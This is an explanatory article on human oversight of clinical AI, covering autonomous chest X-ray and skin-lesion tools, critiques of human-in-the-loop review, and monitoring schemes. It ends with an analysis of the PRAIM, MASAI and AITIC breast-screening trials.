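At the November 2026 panel that Gallagher covered, Samyukta Mullangi suggested allowing AI some autonomy where the value is high and the risk is low, a test that applies to any task. One of her examples, adjusting a drug dose by protocol, seems less risky than choosing the drug because the protocol limits what the software can do. Outside cancer care, Gupta gives the example of UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set its targets and limits. Mullangi also noted that alerts in existing record systems depend on subjective sensitivity settings, so AI would not be the first source of such variation.

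Puneeth Indurlal replied that the practice carries the liability when an AI agent fails. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, a US network of cancer practices, said a recent contract with the AI company Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor. A task could therefore pass Mullangi's test for patients as a group and still be a bad choice for the practice, which would pay for each failure. This supports changing who pays, or insuring the risk, more than it supports requiring a human to review each case.

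The AMA has moved somewhat closer to Mullangi's approach since its June policies. A nonbinding framework it released in October allows oversight to change as evidence about a system grows. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that providers would define what the AI may do and assign accountability according to each party's control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Bilbrey expects autonomy to start with non-clinical tasks such as rescheduling appointments, and he does not expect autonomous clinical decisions within five years. However, two products in Europe already make limited autonomous clinical decisions.

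### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

When ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, classifies an adult chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the report without a radiologist. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink is not a cancer test, but a lung tumour may first appear on a chest X-ray, so a wrongly cleared image could delay a cancer diagnosis. Sectra, a medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, ChestLink launched in 2022 with a CE mark for autonomous analysis, which certifies that it complies with European Union law.

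*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* tested the ChestLink software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Chest radiologists who could not see its results judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the abnormal ones, or 99.1 percent, while the hospitals' own radiology reports had identified only 72.3 percent. But ChestLink reached that figure by sending 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays to a radiologist, including 309 normal ones. It cleared the other 130, ten of which were abnormal, including one with a critical abnormality. The 120 it cleared correctly made up only 7.8 percent of all the X-rays.

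The software would save more work among healthier patients. According to Oxipit's summary of a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays, about half of them normal, it correctly cleared 36.4 percent of the normal ones and flagged 99.8 percent of the abnormal ones. Radiologists would have nearly 18 percent fewer X-rays to read. One clinic in an Oxipit case study uses ChestLink autonomously for occupational health checks, where most people are presumably well.

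*AI Enters the Radiology Department*, written when the product was new, says that Oxipit tests the software on a clinic's own X-rays before the clinic starts using it, and evaluates the results again before allowing autonomous use. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends the autonomous version for departments that already run a semi-autonomous one. These steps can show that the software works poorly with a hospital's machines and patients, but unless someone repeats them, they will miss problems that begin later, such as when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts to see sicker patients.

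ChestLink is certified in Europe, but it is still unclear whether it is good enough for suspected lung cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* asks for more research on ChestLink and several rivals in patients referred from primary care, even when a clinician also reviews the X-ray. NICE published the guidance in 2023 and last updated it in February 2025.

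### DERM and suspected skin cancer

The British company Skin Analytics developed DERM for patients referred by their doctor with a suspicious skin lesion. A member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns it a diagnosis. If the result is benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist reviewing the photograph, and receives advice on what changes to watch for. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. DERM has a CE mark in class III, the highest risk class, and NHS England confirms that the device's authorisation covers use with or without a professional's review.

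NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), stated that the committee wanted more research before the NHS used DERM. A review panel later found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions. The final guidance of May 2025 allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while hospitals and the company collect evidence. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and kept the recommendations.

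The guidance draws on two studies that compared DERM alone with dermatologists:

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, compared with teledermatology | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Specificity, compared with teledermatology | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Sensitivity, compared with face-to-face review | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Specificity, compared with face-to-face review | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, but neither study was designed to show that DERM is equivalent to a dermatologist. DERM's low specificity in the second comparison means it would clear far fewer harmless lesions than a dermatologist who saw the patient.

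Other figures in the guidance give a rough estimate of what a human check would add. Among 10,000 eligible patients, 6 percent of whom have skin cancer, DERM alone would miss 30 of the 600 cancers if its sensitivity were 95 percent. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a professional's review could raise sensitivity to about 98 percent, which would reduce the misses to 12. If DERM cleared 42 percent of the harmless lesions, as the company's economic model assumes, reviewers would have to check about 3,980 cleared patients to find the 18 extra cancers. At the £17 that Skin Analytics charges for a review by its own dermatologist, each extra cancer found would cost about £3,800.

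The reviews also undo much of the time saved. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40 to 50 percent of the discharges DERM recommended. At that rate, they would keep 1,600 to 2,000 of the 3,980 patients on the urgent pathway, nearly all of them without cancer. Even autonomous use may free less time than it seems to. Clinical experts told NICE that many patients might move to the routine queue, because DERM can rule out cancer in someone with an inflammatory skin condition but can't diagnose or treat the condition.

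The guidance requires a professional's review for people with black or brown skin. One of the two studies included no Black patients, and in the other they made up 1 percent. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but the numbers were small. If there had been only 20 cancers, for example, detecting all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent. NHS England also says that patients must give informed consent and that new sites should consider starting with a second reader, then move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the system works locally.

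Rare cancers are harder to plan for. DERM can identify only melanoma and three other cancerous conditions, so it has to give any other skin cancer the wrong label. A dermatologist will see the case if that label is malignant, but nobody will if it is benign. When a lesion has features of several conditions, DERM chooses the most serious diagnosis, and NICE excludes some difficult sites, such as the palms, soles and nails. Studies may contain too few of the rarest cancers to show how often these precautions work.

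When no human reads the cleared cases, a missed cancer is found mainly when the patient notices a change and returns. Skin Analytics gives a discount to hospitals that share biopsy results, but doctors mostly biopsy lesions that looked suspicious, so those results provide little information about the ones DERM cleared. A hospital could have dermatologists check a random sample of cleared cases instead. In the example above, a sample of 400 cleared patients would contain about three missed cancers. If DERM's sensitivity fell from 95 to 90 percent, the sample would contain about six, but about one sample in 12 would contain six or more even if sensitivity had stayed at 95 percent. A hospital would need a much larger sample, or data from many hospitals, to notice the decline quickly.

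## The case that human review is a weak safeguard on its own

A hospital that is nervous about letting DERM discharge patients on its own can have a dermatologist approve each discharge. But the record would look the same whether the dermatologist studied every photograph for a minute or clicked through 40 in a row. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of earlier studies, makes the broader point that a required signature documents a review step but doesn't show that the reviewer had the information, time or power to change anything. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026, *The Lancet*) calls human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection".

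Most of these critics want AI to be supervised, but they object to making an individual clinician the main protection against faulty software. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time.

### Ben Green on oversight rules

The most detailed version of the argument is about government, not medicine. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should supervise algorithms, such as programs that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

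An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. Reviewers with discretion have to do more than approve the output, but they often use that discretion badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges had the opposite problem and often overrode advice to release defendants. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

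Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, the reviewer should understand the software, weigh other information and be free to disagree. Judges already had that freedom. Studies that Green cites found that explanations could make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that training reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

Green also argues that ineffective review does harm, because it makes a bad tool seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. He would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to use it only after public review and approval.

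A tool with a known weakness can be worth keeping if reviewers can recognise the cases it handles badly. For example, an oncologist who knows that a program misreads scanned faxes can read the faxes herself. Green therefore goes too far when he says that policymakers who trust an algorithm only with frequent human overrides should improve it or stop using it. His evidence also comes largely from courts, policing and experiments, and it includes exceptions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and people in some experiments did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. Researchers have directly studied how often clinicians catch errors.

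### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when automation fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not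 to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that the public account left out these other causes.

In a less dramatic case, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a patient at a London doctors' practice was invited to diabetic screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI-generated summary in his record listed the disease, along with suspected heart disease and a hospital address that did not exist. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain and breathlessness, according to the account shared by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. An NHS representative said the practice made "limited use of supervised AI" and attributed the mistake to human error. Human error may account for the final step, since a person was supposed to check the summary, but it doesn't explain why the software falsely listed suspected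 heart disease or establish whether it had made similar errors for other patients.

### Thirty summaries in a day

Suppose an oncologist sees 30 patients in a day and software has summarised each patient's chart. She has two minutes to prepare for each visit, or one hour in total. Checking a summary against the full chart takes 15 minutes, so checking all 30 would take seven and a half hours. She therefore reads the summaries, which are clear and plausible, and approves them without checking them against the charts.

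She might notice an impossible dose or a contradiction, but she is unlikely to notice something the software left out. Green repeats an old observation that employers install machines because they outperform people, then ask the same people to watch for the machines' mistakes. Her problem is slightly different, because the hospital bought the summariser mainly for speed, and she could find most of its errors if she had time. But checking that carefully would use up the hours the summariser saves, so she can't provide both the saved time and the safeguard, even though the hospital can count her approval as both.

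If a missing test result leads to the wrong drug, the clinician's name will be on the note. The developer decided how much detail the summaries would keep, and the hospital decided how many patients she would see, but the chart records neither decision. She would still deserve some of the blame, because she could have opened the one laboratory report that determined the treatment. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used the discharge of newborns as its test case, describes the general problem as responsibility that exceeds the knowledge, time or authority of the person who holds it.

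A 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen sets out four conditions for effective human judgement that can be used to judge her sign-off. Duke Health's *Comment* lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene.

An oncologist reviewing an AI summary of a patient's chart knows a great deal about cancer, but probably doesn't know that the summariser loses details from long charts or that the vendor changed the model last week. Some faults are invisible even to an expert. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), an account of work by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, describes a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise features of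 that hospital's physical environment. A doctor could not have discovered this from one patient's X-ray.

With two minutes per patient, she also doesn't meet the time condition. She has the authority to rewrite any summary, but not to refuse the software or shorten her list of patients. With other tools, even a doctor who has the formal power to disagree can face extra work and legal risk for using it. In Toro-Tobon's example, a doctor sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor overrides the AI, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

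A clinician who spots an omission in an AI summary before prescribing can act on it, but her correction may come too late if the tumour board used the same summary the day before. The correction also fixes only that patient's chart, not the software that produced the summary.

The same oncologist could meet all four conditions later that day when she checks a single chemotherapy order. She knows the drug and the patient, has time to look, and can cancel the order before the pharmacy prepares it. The conditions can help a hospital decide where her review is most useful. They don't specify how much knowledge or time is enough, and Green's evidence suggests that a reviewer with knowledge and authority may still perform badly. A hospital could measure how well its oncologists review by planting known errors in test summaries and counting how many they catch.

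### Controls beyond the reviewer

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, recommend a test of this kind, in which staff receive incorrect advice before a tool goes into use. It is one of a series of checks that range from data quality to incident reporting. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes another option, silent deployment, in which the software runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. The hospital then compares the output with what happened. According to The Regulatory Review, Price would also have developers test how tools perform with very little clinician oversight. If a tool is safe only when an attentive specialist checks it, the hospital needs to know that before using it in a rushed clinic.

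Price suggests that experts audit random samples of a tool's output once it is in use. For LLMs, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising this work by capability, meaning something a model can do, such as summarising or translating, that a hospital may rely on for many tasks. The same model might condense a hospital stay, draft a note from a recorded visit and write a patient's discharge instructions. All three depend on summarising, so a weakness there could affect them all. If departments each monitor their own task, each may see only a few mistakes that look unrelated. Kellogg and colleagues would pool the results for the whole hospital and make a named person responsible for finding the cause.

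Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that each report record the software version, its input and output, what the user did next, how serious the event was and, where possible, how often people had used the tool. Without the number of uses, ten reports could come from a thousand uses or a million. They cite 266 US reports about devices with machine learning, of which 16 percent described actual harm, but that percentage doesn't measure how often the devices cause harm.

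Patients also need a way to report errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told of nerve damage after software changed "null demyelination" to "demyelination". The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors.

Monitoring achieves little unless someone can restrict the tool, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want hospitals to decide in advance what would trigger each step. Withdrawal may be difficult. If oncologists see more patients because an AI tool summarises charts for them, the hospital can't switch it off at short notice without cancelling appointments. Doctors may also have lost some skill (deskilling), so Kellogg and colleagues recommend that they regularly practise important tasks without AI.

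### A test result missing from 2 percent of summaries

Mismatch repair status is a biopsy result that helps predict whether immunotherapy will work. Suppose the summariser omits it from 2 percent of the charts that contain it. An oncologist who reads summaries of 25 such charts a week will encounter one omission every two weeks on average. Each of these summaries will look like that of a patient who never had the test. If she notices a quarter of the omissions, she will find one about every eight weeks, correct it and probably think of it as a slip.

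Her hospital has 40 oncologists, so it produces 1,000 such summaries a week, about 20 of which omit the result. The laboratory's database lists every patient who has a result. A simple program could check whether each of those patients' summaries mentions the result, and would find the 20 omissions in the first week.

The hospital could then look for a cause. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 charts are very long and 18 of the 20 omissions come from them. The omission rate is 9 percent for long charts and 0.25 percent for the others, which suggests that the model loses information when a chart is too long. The developer could have the software condense long charts in stages. The hospital could also check its older summaries and contact the doctors of affected patients.

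If the results exist only in scanned letters, people have to read a sample of charts instead. A random sample of 50 charts has a 36 percent chance of containing no omissions. With 300 charts, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

Pooling audit results helps when each task has only a small sample. Suppose 1 percent of documents normally lack something important, and auditors check 200 documents from each of the three summarising tasks and find four such documents in each sample. Chance alone would produce four or more in a given sample about one time in seven, so no department would have much reason to act. The pooled result is 12 in 600, and chance alone would produce 12 or more about one time in 50.

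Kellogg and colleagues use a similar hypothetical example. They acknowledge that people can't check every measure for every model. They propose having a second LLM screen the output and people review what it flags, but the second model also needs testing because it may miss the same things. The program in the example found the omissions only because someone thought to check for mismatch repair status.

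### Errors that leave no pattern

About 20 patients have incomplete summaries during the week before the hospital finds the fault. Monitoring may lead to a phone call for each of them, but it can't undo a dose of the wrong drug. An oncologist who notices the gap before prescribing can prevent that dose. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers identified 115 actively harmful AI recommendations in 16 Kenyan clinics, and that 67 of them reached the final record. Clinicians presumably rejected the other 48.

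Some errors may also be too rare for monitoring to find. If the software merges the records of two women with the same name only once, an audit of 300 charts will probably miss the mistake. An oncologist who has met the patient may see at once that the summary describes someone else.

The critics can partly answer this, because testing happens before any patient is at risk, and once the hospital knows about the missing biomarker, it can run the laboratory check before the oncologist opens the summary. But such checks work only for faults someone has already discovered. Kellogg and colleagues themselves expect human oversight to remain necessary for very high-risk uses.

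The critics' own proposals also need better evidence. Sebin and Karaman Sebin concede that little research shows that governance reduces harm to patients, and nobody has tested their scheme prospectively. Green's complaint that policymakers require human oversight without showing that it works also applies to these proposals. Many small hospitals also lack the staff to run such controls. A practice with two oncologists would produce only 50 of these summaries a week, with one omission on average, so it would depend on the vendor or on data pooled with other practices.

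Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that giving physicians final responsibility is a poor fit for modern medical technology. In the long run he wants tools that don't depend on constant review, but while clinicians remain in the loop, he would give them narrow, clearly defined jobs. For the oncologist with 30 summaries, the job could be to check the one or two results that determine treatment against the original laboratory reports, which the software would display beside the summary. At 30 seconds per patient, that would take 15 of her 60 minutes.

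## What breast screening trials show about dividing work between AI and radiologists

Breast screening is a good setting for testing whether a human reader is worth keeping, because the radiologist has one narrow job, many women take part, and many missed cancers are found within two or three years. Three large studies, PRAIM, MASAI and AITIC, each tested a different way of dividing the work between AI and radiologists.

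| | Women | Who reads the lowest-risk scans | How the researchers compared screening with and without AI |
|---|---:|---|---|
| PRAIM (Germany) | 461,818 | Two radiologists | Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use AI |
| MASAI (Sweden) | 105,934 | One radiologist | Random assignment |
| AITIC (Spain) | 31,301 | Nobody | Both methods on every woman's scan |

### PRAIM: two radiologists and an alert

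In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus conference follows if either finds something suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied screening at 12 sites where 119 radiologists could use AI software from the Berlin company Vara.

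The software tags the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. As a safety net, it issues an alert for the most suspicious 1.5 percent and marks the suspicious area. The remaining scans get neither a tag nor an alert.

The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. This is an increase of 17.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 5.7 to 30.8 percent. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

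These figures depend heavily on a statistical model. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they decided which software to use for each scan. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, which listed them separately for quick reading, and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The usual viewer could enlarge all four images at once and made consensus conferences easier. As a result, the comparison group had a disproportionate share of suspicious scans.

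Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the tag and the pair of radiologists. Before this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and radiologists using AI recalled more women, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and removed the increase in recalls. The researchers tested their method in several ways, including with a dummy intervention that should have had no effect and had almost none. Even so, the claim that AI did not increase recalls depends on how accurate the statistical adjustment is.

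Some of the authors also have ties to Vara, the software's maker. Their listed affiliations include the company, and Health Imaging identified one of them, Christian Leibig, as working there when it covered an earlier study. The team has published its anonymised data, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

### Errors caught in both directions

PRAIM is useful for judging human review because it recorded how often the AI corrected radiologists and how often radiologists corrected the AI.

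| | AI questions a radiologist's "normal" | Radiologists question the AI's "normal" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scans | 2,233 alerts shown | 154,891 scans tagged |
| Taken further | 1,077 alerts accepted | 8,032 consensus conferences |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 2.7 | 95 |

Radiologists accepted slightly fewer than half of the alerts, so they were not simply obeying the software. The 204 cancers, 142 of them invasive, made up 12 percent of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because for more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, and the other may have noticed the same cancer without help. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. The researchers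 plan to look for those cancers in two to three years of follow-up.

Radiologists read about 7,700 tagged scans for each cancer they found. Each scan was read twice, at an average of 39 seconds per reading in Vara's viewer, so finding each cancer took about 168 hours. That yield is low compared with the safety net's, mainly because the AI had sorted these scans well, so they contained few cancers.

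Radiologists might have found more cancers in these scans if they had not seen the tag. The software also scored the comparison group's scans, but the radiologists' viewer did not show the results. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 comparison scans that the software classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The rate with Vara's viewer was 1.3 per 10,000. At the higher rate, radiologists would have found 36 cancers in the AI group's scans classified as normal, instead of 20.

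Automation bias could explain the gap, but so could chance, which would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. The counts are unadjusted, so the two sets of scans may have differed. Radiologists using Vara's viewer also recalled slightly more of the women with tagged scans (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), which doesn't look like deference to the software. Laboratory studies that deliberately include wrong AI advice test deference more directly.

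### Sixteen seconds per scan

The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged scans, 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for scans in the safety net. A screening examination has four images, so radiologists typically spent about four seconds per image on tagged scans. That may be enough for an experienced radiologist looking at a plainly normal scan. PRAIM can't show whether the tag made radiologists hurry, because the researchers had no way to measure reading times without AI.

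Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 56.7 percent less reading to do. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate would have been 15 percent lower. Based on the counts in the table, this approach would have missed 20 cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group and spared 1,885 women without cancer from being recalled.

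The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study, although those scans would contain a higher proportion of cancers and no easy cases. It also omits any tumour that the AI and both radiologists missed. The researchers waited at least 200 days after each screening, which is long enough to confirm a diagnosis in a woman who was recalled but too short to see most interval cancers.

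### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

In the MASAI trial, one radiologist instead of two read most scans. Two radiologists read only the scans that the AI system Transpara scored 10 out of 10 for risk, about a tenth of the total. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without the software's marks and then with them. They were supposed to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

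A computer assigned each woman to AI-supported or standard screening after her images were taken, so neither she nor the person taking the images could influence the assignment. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. This avoided the problem that forced the PRAIM researchers to change their analysis.

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group (46,345 versus 83,231). In the full trial, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, gives the ratio of these rates as 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.51, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

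### 82 interval cancers compared with 93

A method that finds more cancers could still miss the dangerous ones, so the main outcome of MASAI was the interval cancer rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 women with AI and 93 without, out of about 53,000 in each group. The difference is about two interval cancers per 10,000 women screened.

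The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, hence the widely reported 12 percent reduction. The confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with about 60 to 110 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 93 in the standard group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 41 percent of the time.

The trial therefore established that the AI method is non-inferior, meaning that it is not worse by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18 percent more interval cancers, just within the 20 percent margin. Lång and colleagues chose that margin by weighing interval cancers against the reduction in radiologists' work. Relative to the standard group, a 20 percent increase would mean about 3.5 additional interval cancers per 10,000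 women. Whether that is acceptable in exchange for 44 percent less reading is a value judgement.

MASAI also met its margin only because the AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93, the confidence interval would have extended to about 33 percent more interval cancers in the AI group, and the trial would have been inconclusive.

Some accounts claim more than this. Lund University promises "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, and The ASCO Post titled its article *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 vs. 89), fewer large ones (38 vs. 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 vs. 59). Gommers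 and colleagues report these numbers only descriptively, and the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

The result for sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3 percent of the time. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

MASAI can't show whether the marks, the risk scores or the instruction to recall women in the top 1 percent led radiologists to find the additional cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who did not take part, listed other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Sixteen radiologists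 did all the reading at a single unit in Malmö.

The software has also improved since MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in that trial with a later one on 117,709 examinations. The chance that a scan with a cancer found at screening would score higher than a scan without cancer rose from 94.9 to 97.6 percent. MASAI's results may therefore understate what the current version can do.

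The trial supports having one radiologist instead of two read the scans of about 90 percent of women, but it provides no direct evidence about screening without a radiologist. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still reads every scan.

### AITIC: scans that no radiologist reads

Unlike the retrospective studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AITIC trial tested autonomous triage on women as they came for screening in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. A team led by the radiologist Esperanza Elías-Cabot reported the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).

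Two radiologists read every woman's scan in the usual way, and the researchers applied a second method to the same scans in parallel. In the second method, scans that Transpara classified as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist's reading, and two separate readings with AI support decided the rest. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to the role separation that Rajpurkar and Topol propose, although radiologists and AI still share the riskier scans.

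The AI method reduced reading by 63.6 percent and raised the cancer detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, an increase of 15.2 percent (confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4 percent). But it also increased recalls by 14.8 percent (confidence interval 9.0 to 20.6 percent). The researchers had hoped to show that the recall rate was non-inferior, but it was not. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, but wrongly describes this as non-inferior. Among the 31,301 women, the AI method would have led to about 30 more cancer diagnoses and 220 more recalls, or roughly seven extra recalls per extra cancer.

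Nearly all of the increase in cancer detection and recalls came from ordinary mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. About 45 percent of the women had tomosynthesis instead, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. For them, detection and recalls stayed about the same, while the AI method saved slightly more reading, 65.5 percent. A programme that already uses tomosynthesis might therefore save radiologists' time without finding more cancers.

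Recalls rose in Córdoba, whereas the PRAIM calculation predicted a fall. An unread scan can't lead to a recall in either study, so the additional recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support. The local rule for disagreements may be one reason. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier paper from the same programme, Córdoba recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to, with no consensus meeting. In Germany, a consensus conference can dismiss a suspicion that the software has prompted. The effect of leaving low-risk scans unread may therefore depend on how a programme handles the remaining scans.

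### Cancers that both methods miss

AITIC is a paired trial, meaning that it applied both methods to every woman. This makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate groups, which would differ by chance in how many women have cancer. Only the cases in which the methods disagree are informative.

An invented example with 10,000 women shows what such a trial can measure:

| | Standard reading finds the cancer | Standard reading misses it |
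|---|---:|---:|
| AI method finds the cancer | 55 | 18 |
| AI method misses it | 8 | Unknown |

The AI method finds 73 cancers, 16 percent more than the 63 found by standard reading. This comparison doesn't depend on how many cancers both methods missed, but sensitivity does. If both methods missed the same 5 cancers, sensitivity would be 85 percent for the AI method and 73 percent for standard reading. If they missed the same 40, the figures would be 60 and 52 percent.

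Follow-up can fill in the last cell as interval cancers appear, but it can't provide a separate interval cancer rate for each method. Doctors can act on a suspicious finding from either method, so a woman whose cancer only the standard readers noticed gets treatment. Nobody can then observe what would have happened if the cancer had been missed. It might have become a dangerous interval cancer, or the next screening might have found it while it was still small.

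The paired design shows how many cancers radiologists find that the AI method misses, which is one harm of leaving scans unread. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI method missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. For ten of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, so these may have been hard to see. The counts should be treated with caution because they imply a net gain of 43 cancers, while the published detection rates imply about 30.

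Everyone in AITIC also had a human reader. The trial shows what the AI method would have decided, but not how radiologists would behave over several years if they never saw an easy scan, or whether women would accept a normal result that no radiologist had checked.

### Overdiagnosis

All three studies found more cancers with AI, but some of the additional diagnoses may have harmed women through overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. These women have surgery, and perhaps other treatment, without any benefit. A false positive is different because further tests show that the woman doesn't have cancer. Doctors can't identify individual cases of overdiagnosis because nobody can know how a tumour would have behaved if a surgeon hadn't removed it.

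The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are confined to a milk duct. Only some cases ever become invasive.

| | In situ, without AI | In situ, with AI | Invasive, without AI | Invasive, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| MASAI, cancers among the first 80,000 women | 38 | 60 | 165 | 184 |

In PRAIM, DCIS accounted for about six in ten of the additional cancers. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Radiologists using AI found more slow-growing grade 1 invasive tumours and slightly fewer fast-growing grade 3 ones, although the grade 3 difference was only just statistically significant. ScreenPoint Medical reports a similar pattern in AITIC, with 35 percent more in situ cancers and 10 percent more invasive ones.

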